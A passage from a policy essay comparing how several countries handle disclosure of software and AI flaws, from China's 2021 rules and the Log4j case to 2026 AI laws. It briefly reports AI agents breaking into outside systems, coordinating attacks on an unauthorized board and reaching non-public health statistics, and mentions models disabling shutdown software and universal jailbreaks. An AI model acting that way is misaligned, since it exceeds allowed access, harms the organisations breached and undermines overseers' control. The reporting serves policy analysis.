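| A company must repair flaws promptly and warn users who need to act | Users are safer |
| Researchers may not publish a flaw before the maker offers a repair, unless they consult the maker and two ministries approve | Researchers can't set a public deadline |
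| Researchers may not publish tools made for exploiting a flaw | Attackers get less help, but others find it harder to check the claim |
| Researchers may not deliberately exaggerate a danger | A disputed warning could bring trouble |
| Researchers may not share unpublished flaws with anyone abroad except the product's maker | Foreign colleagues can't help to study them |
| Nobody may publish flaws without permission during major national events | A political calendar can delay a warning |
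| Anyone who sets up a platform to collect flaws must register it | Officials know who organizes this work |

Parts of these rules match good practice elsewhere and provide a standard public good. Publishing a flaw before a fix exists can help criminals, and makers in every country should fix their products. Companies must also maintain a channel for receiving reports and keep the records for at least six months.

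The rules differ most from common practice in who learns of a flaw and who decides when to publish. They require companies to report flaws to the state within two days but only encourage independent researchers to report them. But a researcher who wants to publish has to work with the company on a repair, and the company must then report the flaw. Cary and Del Rosso explain that the ministry therefore learns of the researcher's discovery anyway.

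Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a Chinese payment app on a Monday and tells its maker the same day. The ministry should have the details by Wednesday. If the repair takes six months, the researcher must stay silent until it is done unless the authorities agree to earlier publication. Under a 90-day disclosure deadline, the maker would have faced public embarrassment halfway through the repair. The pollution experiment suggests that this silence matters, because local regulators responded much more strongly to public complaints than to private ones.

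Scott and colleagues also criticize the rules for not specifying how serious a flaw must be before a company has to report it, or exactly which companies and people count as product providers. Vague rules let officials choose when to enforce them, and cautious researchers may avoid even work that the rules permit.

### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

The best-known test came within three months and involved Log4j, free software that other programs use to record what they do. On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun, a security researcher at Alibaba Cloud, emailed the Apache Software Foundation team that maintains Log4j about a severe flaw in it. An attacker could exploit it in many ways, including by typing a message into the chat of a server for the video game Minecraft. By some estimates, a tenth of digital systems were vulnerable. By 9 December, Chen had written again to warn the team that people were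 discussing the flaw in security forums.

Later that month, the industry ministry suspended for six months its partnership with Alibaba Cloud for sharing information about cyber threats. The Hong Kong newspaper SCMP, citing Chinese media, reported that the company had not immediately told the ministry about the flaw. According to Silicon UK's *China Government Suspends Partnership With Alibaba Over Log4j*, the complaint was that Alibaba had reported it to Apache first. SCMP reported that Alibaba Cloud said it had not initially realized how severe the flaw was and "did not share the information" with the government in time.

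The legal basis for the penalty is uncertain. The ministry may have applied the 2021 rules or relied on its partnership contract with Alibaba Cloud. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that the contract was more likely. The two-day reporting duty most clearly covers flaws in a company's own products, and Log4j belonged to Apache. Cary and Del Rosso, however, think companies must also report flaws in products they use.

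Chen's email seems to have complied with the rules, which allow researchers to tell a foreign maker about a flaw and require companies to alert the makers of components they use. Alibaba's offence was apparently failing to tell the ministry as well.

A report within two days would have reached the ministry by 26 November. The ministry and anyone it informed would have known about the flaw for 13 days before Chen's second warning. They could have used that time to protect Chinese networks or to break into foreign ones.

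The penalty looks mild beside the $2.8 billion antitrust fine that Alibaba received earlier the same year. Alibaba's wider conflict with the government may also have influenced the ministry's decision. *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch*, an article in the state-run Global Times, cited experts who called the suspension a warning to other technology companies. Scott and colleagues quote a concern from the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the Log4j episode, about "a chilling effect on future coordinated disclosure".

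### Where the reports go

The industry ministry passes reports to the public security ministry and to CNCERT, the national computer emergency team. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the reports could then reach the partner organizations of a database that CNCERT runs. These partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and a Chinese military contractor linked to the hacking of an American health insurer.

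State security also runs a separate database of software flaws, and its private partners must report flaws to it. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 of these companies, with at least 1,190 researchers working on such flaws. Together they report at least 1,955 flaws a year, of which at least 141 are critical. These staff figures are far more exact than any available for CnAISDA, and they describe people who supply information to an intelligence agency.

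The public seems to have learned less about flaws after the rules took effect. CNCERT published fewer of them in its database, and in 2022 it stopped publishing flaws in industrial control systems, which run equipment such as factory machinery. Cary and Del Rosso think CNCERT was probably waiting for repairs before publishing. The delay may have protected some factories from attackers, but it also left operators without warnings they could have acted on.

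Some evidence suggests that the state also used flaws to attack others. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, concludes that state security exploits flaws submitted to the government. Microsoft saw Chinese hacking groups use more previously unknown flaws after the rules took effect. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) takes this as a sign that early fears about the rules had probably come true. But Microsoft had less than a year of data and couldn't show that any particular flaw had come from a mandatory report.

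The case supports part of the theory of coordination goods, because the state gained information while outsiders lost some freedom to share it. But officials appear to have wanted to know about the flaws mainly for cyber defence and espionage, and there is little sign that they feared researchers would organize protests. The closest sign of such a fear is the restriction on publishing during major national events. An autocrat can therefore weaken independent scrutiny for reasons that have little to do with keeping citizens from organizing.

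### Did Chinese researchers stop reporting flaws?

Scott and colleagues looked for a drop in research by counting how often software companies credited Chinese organizations with finding flaws. They found no significant effect of the rules at Apple or VMware, but the effect at Microsoft seemed large. Microsoft credited Chinese organizations 59 times in June 2020 and 11 times in July. Over the following months, the average number of credits was 61% lower than the earlier trend and other countries' reports would predict.

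Splitting the credits by company suggests that the rules probably weren't the cause, although they looked like the obvious one because the draft reporting duty first became public in July 2020.

| Organization | Credits before July 2020 | Credits after | When they fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qihoo 360 | 691 | 11 | July 2020 |
| Tencent | 190 | 11 | A few months later |
| Baidu | 30 | 3 | Around early 2019 |
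| Alibaba | 25 | 5 | Around early 2019 |
| All Chinese organizations | 1,090 | 230 | Mostly July 2020 |

Qihoo 360 accounts for 680 of the 860 lost credits. The United States had placed the company under trade restrictions on 5 June 2020, which probably explains most of the drop. The totals also cover periods of different lengths, so they are unsuitable for comparing rates before and after.

As credits to Chinese organizations fell, reports credited to individuals, to organizations of unknown nationality, or to nobody rose by a similar amount. Some Chinese researchers may have kept reporting flaws but avoided public credit because of the American restrictions or the coming Chinese rules. This would have little effect on software repair, since an anonymous report works as well as a signed one, but it would hinder independent scrutiny, because researchers need public recognition to find colleagues,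 funding and an audience.

### From software flaws to AI flaws

The 2021 rules are still part of Chinese cybersecurity law. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide to the current regulations (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), includes them. The authorities have also begun to collect flaws in AI products specifically. CAICT launched a database for them in December 2025 under the industry ministry's guidance, according to an item carried by Webull, an investment platform.

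An error that lets a stranger read other people's conversations with a chatbot is plainly a software flaw. It is harder to classify a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, or a model's tendency to disable shutdown software. If officials treated these as flaws too, researchers would have to wait for the developer to offer a fix before publishing. That wait could last indefinitely, because developers often can't fully correct such behaviour and can't recall models that people have already downloaded.

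The ban on sharing unpublished flaws abroad could be just as damaging. A Chinese researcher who found that a domestic model gave dangerous advice on viruses might not be allowed to ask a British laboratory to check the result. Fangcun AI published its DeepSeek results, which suggests that officials don't apply the rules this broadly, at least to tests of how a model behaves. But the rules are vague enough that officials could start doing so without a new law.

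AI will probably also increase the number of ordinary software flaws reported to the state. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find such flaws. If Z.ai's security partners use it to find 100 flaws in Chinese office software and tell the makers, the makers should report all 100 to the ministry within two days. In 2022, Scott and colleagues already doubted that the ministry could handle the volume of reports it demanded.

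The state does publish some of what it learns. Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026) describes an April bulletin from state security's vulnerability database about a surge in AI-related flaws. In March, the intelligence agency issued guidance titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" on the OpenClaw agent. The phrase passed a million views on the social network RedNote, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

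A warning seen a million times can become common knowledge, but the agency chose which danger to discuss and what to say about it.

### Tolerance and self-censorship

Known cases of AI safety researchers being punished would be strong evidence of suppression, but the absence of such cases would be weak evidence that researchers are free. Suppose 50 researchers in a country want to publish studies of how the police use facial recognition.

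| What officials do | How researchers respond | Studies published | Researchers punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate the studies | All publish | 50 | 0 |
| Punish one author in five | All publish anyway | 50 | 10 |
| Punish the first author | The other 49 give up | 1 | 1 |
| Would punish any author | All expect this and stay silent | 0 | 0 |

The number of publications on a sensitive subject is more useful evidence of what a government tolerates than the number of arrests. Arrests can be rare either because the government allows the research or because researchers are too afraid to do it, but more studies appear where the government allows them. By that measure, China tolerates at least some critical testing of commercial AI models. The equivalent evidence for state uses of AI would be critical studies of police, court or security systems by researchers who still live in China.

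Even a count of studies could mislead if few researchers were interested in the subject or if the police refused to give them data. Anonymous surveys could reveal which projects researchers had dropped and why, although frightened people may not trust a promise of anonymity. One could also compare what the same people publish before and after they move abroad. If many began studying Chinese police systems only after leaving, lack of interest probably would not explain their earlier silence.

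## Other autocracies and democracies compared

Governments of every kind like to learn about AI dangers before the public does. In 2026 the United States kept its framework for testing new models confidential, and for several weeks it asked companies to withhold some models from British testers. Secrecy about tests therefore does little to distinguish autocracies from democracies. The democracies differ more clearly from Vietnam, Russia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in what people outside the government could say and do after something went wrong.

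This section compares the countries by whether their rules address severe risks, who tests AI systems, who may publish the findings, and whom the law protects when they speak out.

### Vietnam's law

Vietnam, a one-party state like China, passed a general AI law in December 2025 that took effect on 1 March 2026. The government's news site, VGP, published a full translation, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law sorts AI systems into three risk levels. High-risk systems could significantly harm people's lives, health or rights, or national security. Medium-risk systems could mislead people who don't realize they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk.

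No level specifically covers catastrophic risk. Classification depends on a system's effects on rights, safety and security, the sector that uses it, and the number of people it reaches. A chatbot that gave a few hundred subscribers effective advice on growing viruses might not count as high-risk. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins explains that the heavier duties apply only to systems on a list that the prime minister issued in June 2026, so a dangerous model that isn't on the list would not be subject to them.

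Providers classify their own systems and notify the science ministry of any in the upper two levels. For some high-risk systems, a registered or recognized organization must check that the system meets the legal requirements before anyone uses it. Providers can check other high-risk systems themselves. The assessors must be independent, but the state monitors them.

Vietnam's law makes more information public than the theory of coordination goods suggests. Government agencies that use high-risk AI must write an impact assessment and publish it, leaving out state secrets, business secrets and personal data. Inspectors' conclusions and penalties are also supposed to become public. A Vietnamese newspaper could in principle use these documents to report on a welfare ministry's faulty software.

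It could not use them to report on the secret police, because the law exempts AI used solely for defence and security. This fits Lorentzen's account of a ruler who exposes ordinary officials and protects the security services. But the European Union's AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so such an exemption is not unique to autocracies.

The law is less favourable to independent investigators. It forbids exploiting AI research, assessment or auditing for acts "contrary to the provisions of law". Vietnam's criminal code punishes propaganda against the state, so an auditor who published a list of the political questions a chatbot avoids might worry about both laws. The AI law has no clause to protect whistleblowers, although the authorities must deal with "complaints and denunciations" they receive.

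### Russia drops its security checks

Russia's president signed an AI law in July 2026, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The law covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Pepeliaev Group, describes two categories, "sovereign" and "national" models, whose developers can receive state support. To qualify, a model must have a Russian-controlled developer, use Russian data centres, and comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

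From March 2027, developers of these models must take security measures and keep enough documentation for someone to assess the model's safety. Other developers have no such duty. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, add that the government will decide how to check compliance with the values and may reserve some uses for sovereign and national models, though foreign models remain legal.

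An earlier draft went much further. Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* reports that it would have required operators to test their systems for uses that could break Russian law, and federal bodies to verify the security of "trusted" models. Parliament removed the provisions on trusted models, and Denuo (2026), another law firm, describes the final text as mainly an incentive for developers.

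This counts against the idea that autocrats will readily adopt control-oriented AI safety. Confidential security checks by federal agencies would have given the Kremlin information without helping its opponents organize, yet Russia dropped them and kept the check on values. One explanation is that Russia has few advanced models of its own to check. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that almost all the country's major AI systems are based on foreign models. The government may also hesitate to burden an industry it is trying to build. Neither explanation has much to do with fear of protest, though that fear might explain why Russia kept the check on values.

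### The UAE and the prediction about oil

The UAE, a federation of seven monarchies, has no general AI law, according to Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*. In June 2026 it created an authority for AI and data that reports to the cabinet, with the minister for AI in charge. So far the authority's announced powers mostly concern the federal government's own systems.

In May 2026 the UAE's Cyber Security Council announced a National AI Test and Validation Lab, set up with the American company Cisco and a local firm, Open Innovation AI. Open Innovation AI (2026) lists checks for jailbreaks, leaked data, tampered models and the risks of giving agents access to other software. Systems that pass will receive a national certification mark. A state council governs the laboratory, although the announcement calls the assessment "independent". The announcement does not mention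 publishing scores or naming systems that fail.

The UAE government also monitors its own AI closely. It wants AI agents to deliver half of federal services within two years. Omar Al Olama, the AI minister, said in Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) that every government agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and "thoughts", and that people and other agents audit them continuously. Officials judged about 30% of services too risky to automate. Al Olama also urged countries to agree first on the most extreme risks, beginning with weapons that can decide to kill.

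Free resources such as oil should make it easier for a ruler to suppress coordination goods, and Egorov, Guriev and Sonin expect an oil-rich ruler to care less about honest reports from officials. The UAE's control tower does not fit the second prediction well. A country can sell oil even when its public services are run badly, but a government that gives half its services to software needs to know when the software fails. The UAE also hopes AI will add about $91 billion to its economy, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), so it has foreign investors and customers to reassure.

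Data protection shows how those customers might matter. Morgan Lewis reports that regulators in two of the country's free zones, areas with their own business rules, issue decisions and impose sanctions. On the mainland, the data protection law has been in force for years, but the government still hasn't issued the regulations needed to apply it. An oil-rich ruler may therefore accept credible enforcement where international business expects it and feel less urgency elsewhere.

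Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, called for independent safety checks in October 2026, arguing that a model's builder should not be solely responsible for declaring it safe (Khaleej Times, *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances*, 2026). He is also secretary general of the state research council whose laboratory builds the Falcon models, so his principle would apply to his own organization. But he didn't say that reviewers should choose their own questions or publish the answers, so the laboratory could meet his request without the kind of independent scrutiny that matters for coordination.

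The table compares the three countries on the four questions.

| | Severe risk | Who tests | What the public may learn | Protection for speaking out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | No separate category | Providers, or assessors that the state monitors | Impact assessments of state systems, inspection findings and penalties, with exceptions | No whistleblower clause in the AI law |
| Russia | No specific duty in the lawyers' summaries | Not settled; the government will set the procedure for the check on values | No duty to publish test results in the summaries | None in the summaries |
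| UAE | In officials' speeches, and partly in tests of agents | A state laboratory with two companies | Which systems have a certification mark | No general AI law that could provide it |

Russia and the UAE both earn a lot from oil and gas, while Vietnam, like China, depends much more on manufacturing. Vietnam also has stronger duties to publish than Russia or the UAE, as the prediction about free resources implies. However, Vietnam and China are also both ruled by communist parties, and neighbours often borrow each other's laws. Four countries are too few to separate these explanations. Vietnam's duties are also new, and operators of existing systems have 12 to 18 months from March 2026 to comply, so there is little evidence yet on whether agencies will publish anything embarrassing.

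### From safety to security in Britain and the United States

Two democracies shifted their government AI testing institutes towards national security in 2025. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with free speech or decide what counts as bias. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to concentrate on demonstrable risks, including cyber and biological ones, and on foreign AI systems.

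Protection against weapons and hackers is a standard public good, while work on bias gives particular groups a shared grievance. Both governments therefore moved in the direction the theory predicts for an autocrat. But they gave almost the opposite reason to an autocrat's, saying the change would get the state out of judging speech. Neither government stopped universities or campaigners from studying bias.

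The US government soon made political demands of its own. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should not favour. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, called for CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and for the government to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk.

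The order is a form of content control, but narrower than China's. A company that ignores it loses federal contracts but can still sell its chatbot to everyone else. Russia's new law is a closer parallel, because it also attaches political conditions to state support and some state uses while leaving other models legal. The order could still affect ordinary users if a developer found it simpler to train one model for all its customers. American newspapers are free to expose such a change, and researchers can test for it by asking the model the same questions before and after.

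The British institute kept publishing under its new name. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* describes a public report from December 2025 in which testers said they had found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined. They also reported that safeguards had improved. Finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many kinds of forbidden request, had taken them minutes on earlier models but took several hours on later ones.

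But the institute can test only what companies give it. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. ITPro reports that no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior US official said the White House had asked companies to hold models back so that it could secure American systems first.

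This policy nearly banned someone else's tests, so it looks more like resistance to scrutiny than secrecy alone does. But the British institute is a foreign government body, not a group of citizens, and wanting to repair vulnerable systems first is a reasonable motive. The policy was also short-lived. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the institute had access again by mid-October, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Asked whether the access would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

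Governments with very different political systems easily agree to protect the technology itself, and such agreements do not require a monarchy to admit auditors. In November 2026 the UAE and Qatar joined the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and others in signing a declaration on safeguarding AI supply chains from theft and hostile buyers, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

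### What the law does for outsiders

Democracies have begun to give AI employees and auditors some legal support, but it is patchy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects staff whose job is to assess or manage severe incidents if they warn of a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. It protects warnings to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to address the problem, but not warnings to a newspaper. The findings therefore go mainly to the state and the developer, as an autocrat might want.

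European law goes further. The AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. It protects those who go to the press after the authorities have failed to act in time, or because they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. But the report has to concern a breach of the rules, so the directive might not protect someone who warns of a new danger that no rule covers.

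Illinois will add an audit requirement in 2028, which will help outsiders only to the extent that the public can read the audits. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, but the Associated Press reported that it is voluntary, so a company could withdraw without breaking the law.

Britain provides less support for independent scrutiny of AI developers. A House of Commons committee found that independent evaluators had no guaranteed access to models and that whistleblowers lacked sufficient protection, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Former employees had told the committee that contracts and financial pressures discouraged staff from raising concerns. The government has promised stronger safeguards, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace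 Institute, a British research body, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

The three autocracies' AI programmes face no scrutiny equivalent to the committee's report. Members of Parliament took evidence from critics and published a list of ten weaknesses in their own country's safeguards. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes how ControlAI, a nonprofit, drafted a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which an MP introduced in September 2026. Few such bills pass, but this one gave people worried about AI a specific demand to unite behind.

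### What became public in 2026

The year's accidents allow a different comparison, of how bad news was handled in practice. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board and about 700 had joined the attack. Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organizations.

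While reviewing other incidents, OpenAI found that an agent had also reached non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The dates below come mostly from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent accesses the statistics | 0 |
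| August | OpenAI learns of the breach | 44 to 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a publicly listed government address | 84 |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | Nearly 100 |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions at a public hearing in Sydney | 110 |

Democracy did not help Australia discover the breach in the first 84 days. No auditor, journalist or whistleblower revealed it, and the government hadn't noticed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone.

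On paper, Vietnam's law would have served the government better. It requires developers to promptly notify the authorities of serious AI incidents, including those that significantly harm cybersecurity. Australia was still considering mandatory reporting in October. A breach of non-sensitive statistics might not have been serious enough to require a report, and Vietnam's law might not cover a training run in another country. Even so, its rule is stronger for a government that wants to learn of incidents early.

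The Australian government acted quickly once it knew. Albanese announced the breach about two weeks after the email, and a committee of government, opposition and independent members then questioned OpenAI in public. Kwon apologized. He also said OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Public embarrassment may have caused the improvement, much as public complaints worked better than private ones in the Chinese pollution experiment. But OpenAI had also begun to monitor its training in real time and could detect breaches sooner.

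An autocrat might not object to a hearing like this one. Its main target was an American company, and a Chinese or Russian official could enjoy watching a foreign executive apologize. The inquiry did expose a weakness in the Australian government's defences, which the government then began to review. A public hearing on how a country's own police or spies use AI would be a harder test for any government, and none of these events went that far.

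*Pacing the Frontier*, the joint statement that more than 1,000 AI employees signed in July 2026, is a purer example of coordination. California's whistleblower clause covers confidential warnings about specific dangers, so it would do little to protect someone who signed a general appeal. The signers were probably protected by their value to employers, their numbers, and a wider freedom to speak that existed long before AI.

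### What a few chosen countries can show

These cases are enough to disprove sweeping claims about democracies and autocracies. The United States kept its own safety tests confidential, so democratic governments don't always publish theirs. Democratic governments also impose political conditions on AI models. Russia removed an extensive system of confidential testing from its draft, so not all autocracies build one. An autocracy can at least write public reporting on state systems into law, as Vietnam has.

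The cases are much weaker evidence that democracy causes more scrutiny. Consider three autocracies (Vietnam, Russia and the UAE) and three democracies (the United States, Britain and Australia). If political systems made no difference and exactly three of the six countries allowed some activity, such as publishing outside audits, those three would all be democracies by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three countries from six. With four unrelated questions of this kind, the chance of at least one such split would be about 19%. The real odds of being misled are higher, because nobody picked these countries at random and the most newsworthy events happened where reporters were free to cover them.

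The countries also differ in ways unrelated to elections. The United States has the leading AI companies, so more goes wrong there and more employees know about it. Britain and Australia share a language with those companies and are close allies of the United States. The comparison is also partly circular, since a free press and open parliamentary hearings are part of what people mean by democracy, and democracies would therefore be expected to allow more of them when the subject is AI.

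A better comparison would look at the same kind of event in many countries. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations around the world about cybersecurity incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age. If enough of them were in autocracies, a researcher could record how long each took to tell the public, and whether journalists or legislators could then ask questions. Because the company and the type of failure would be similar, the effect of the political system would be easier to isolate. Researchers would need OpenAI's full list, because a news search would miss the organizations that stayed silent, which matter most to the comparison.
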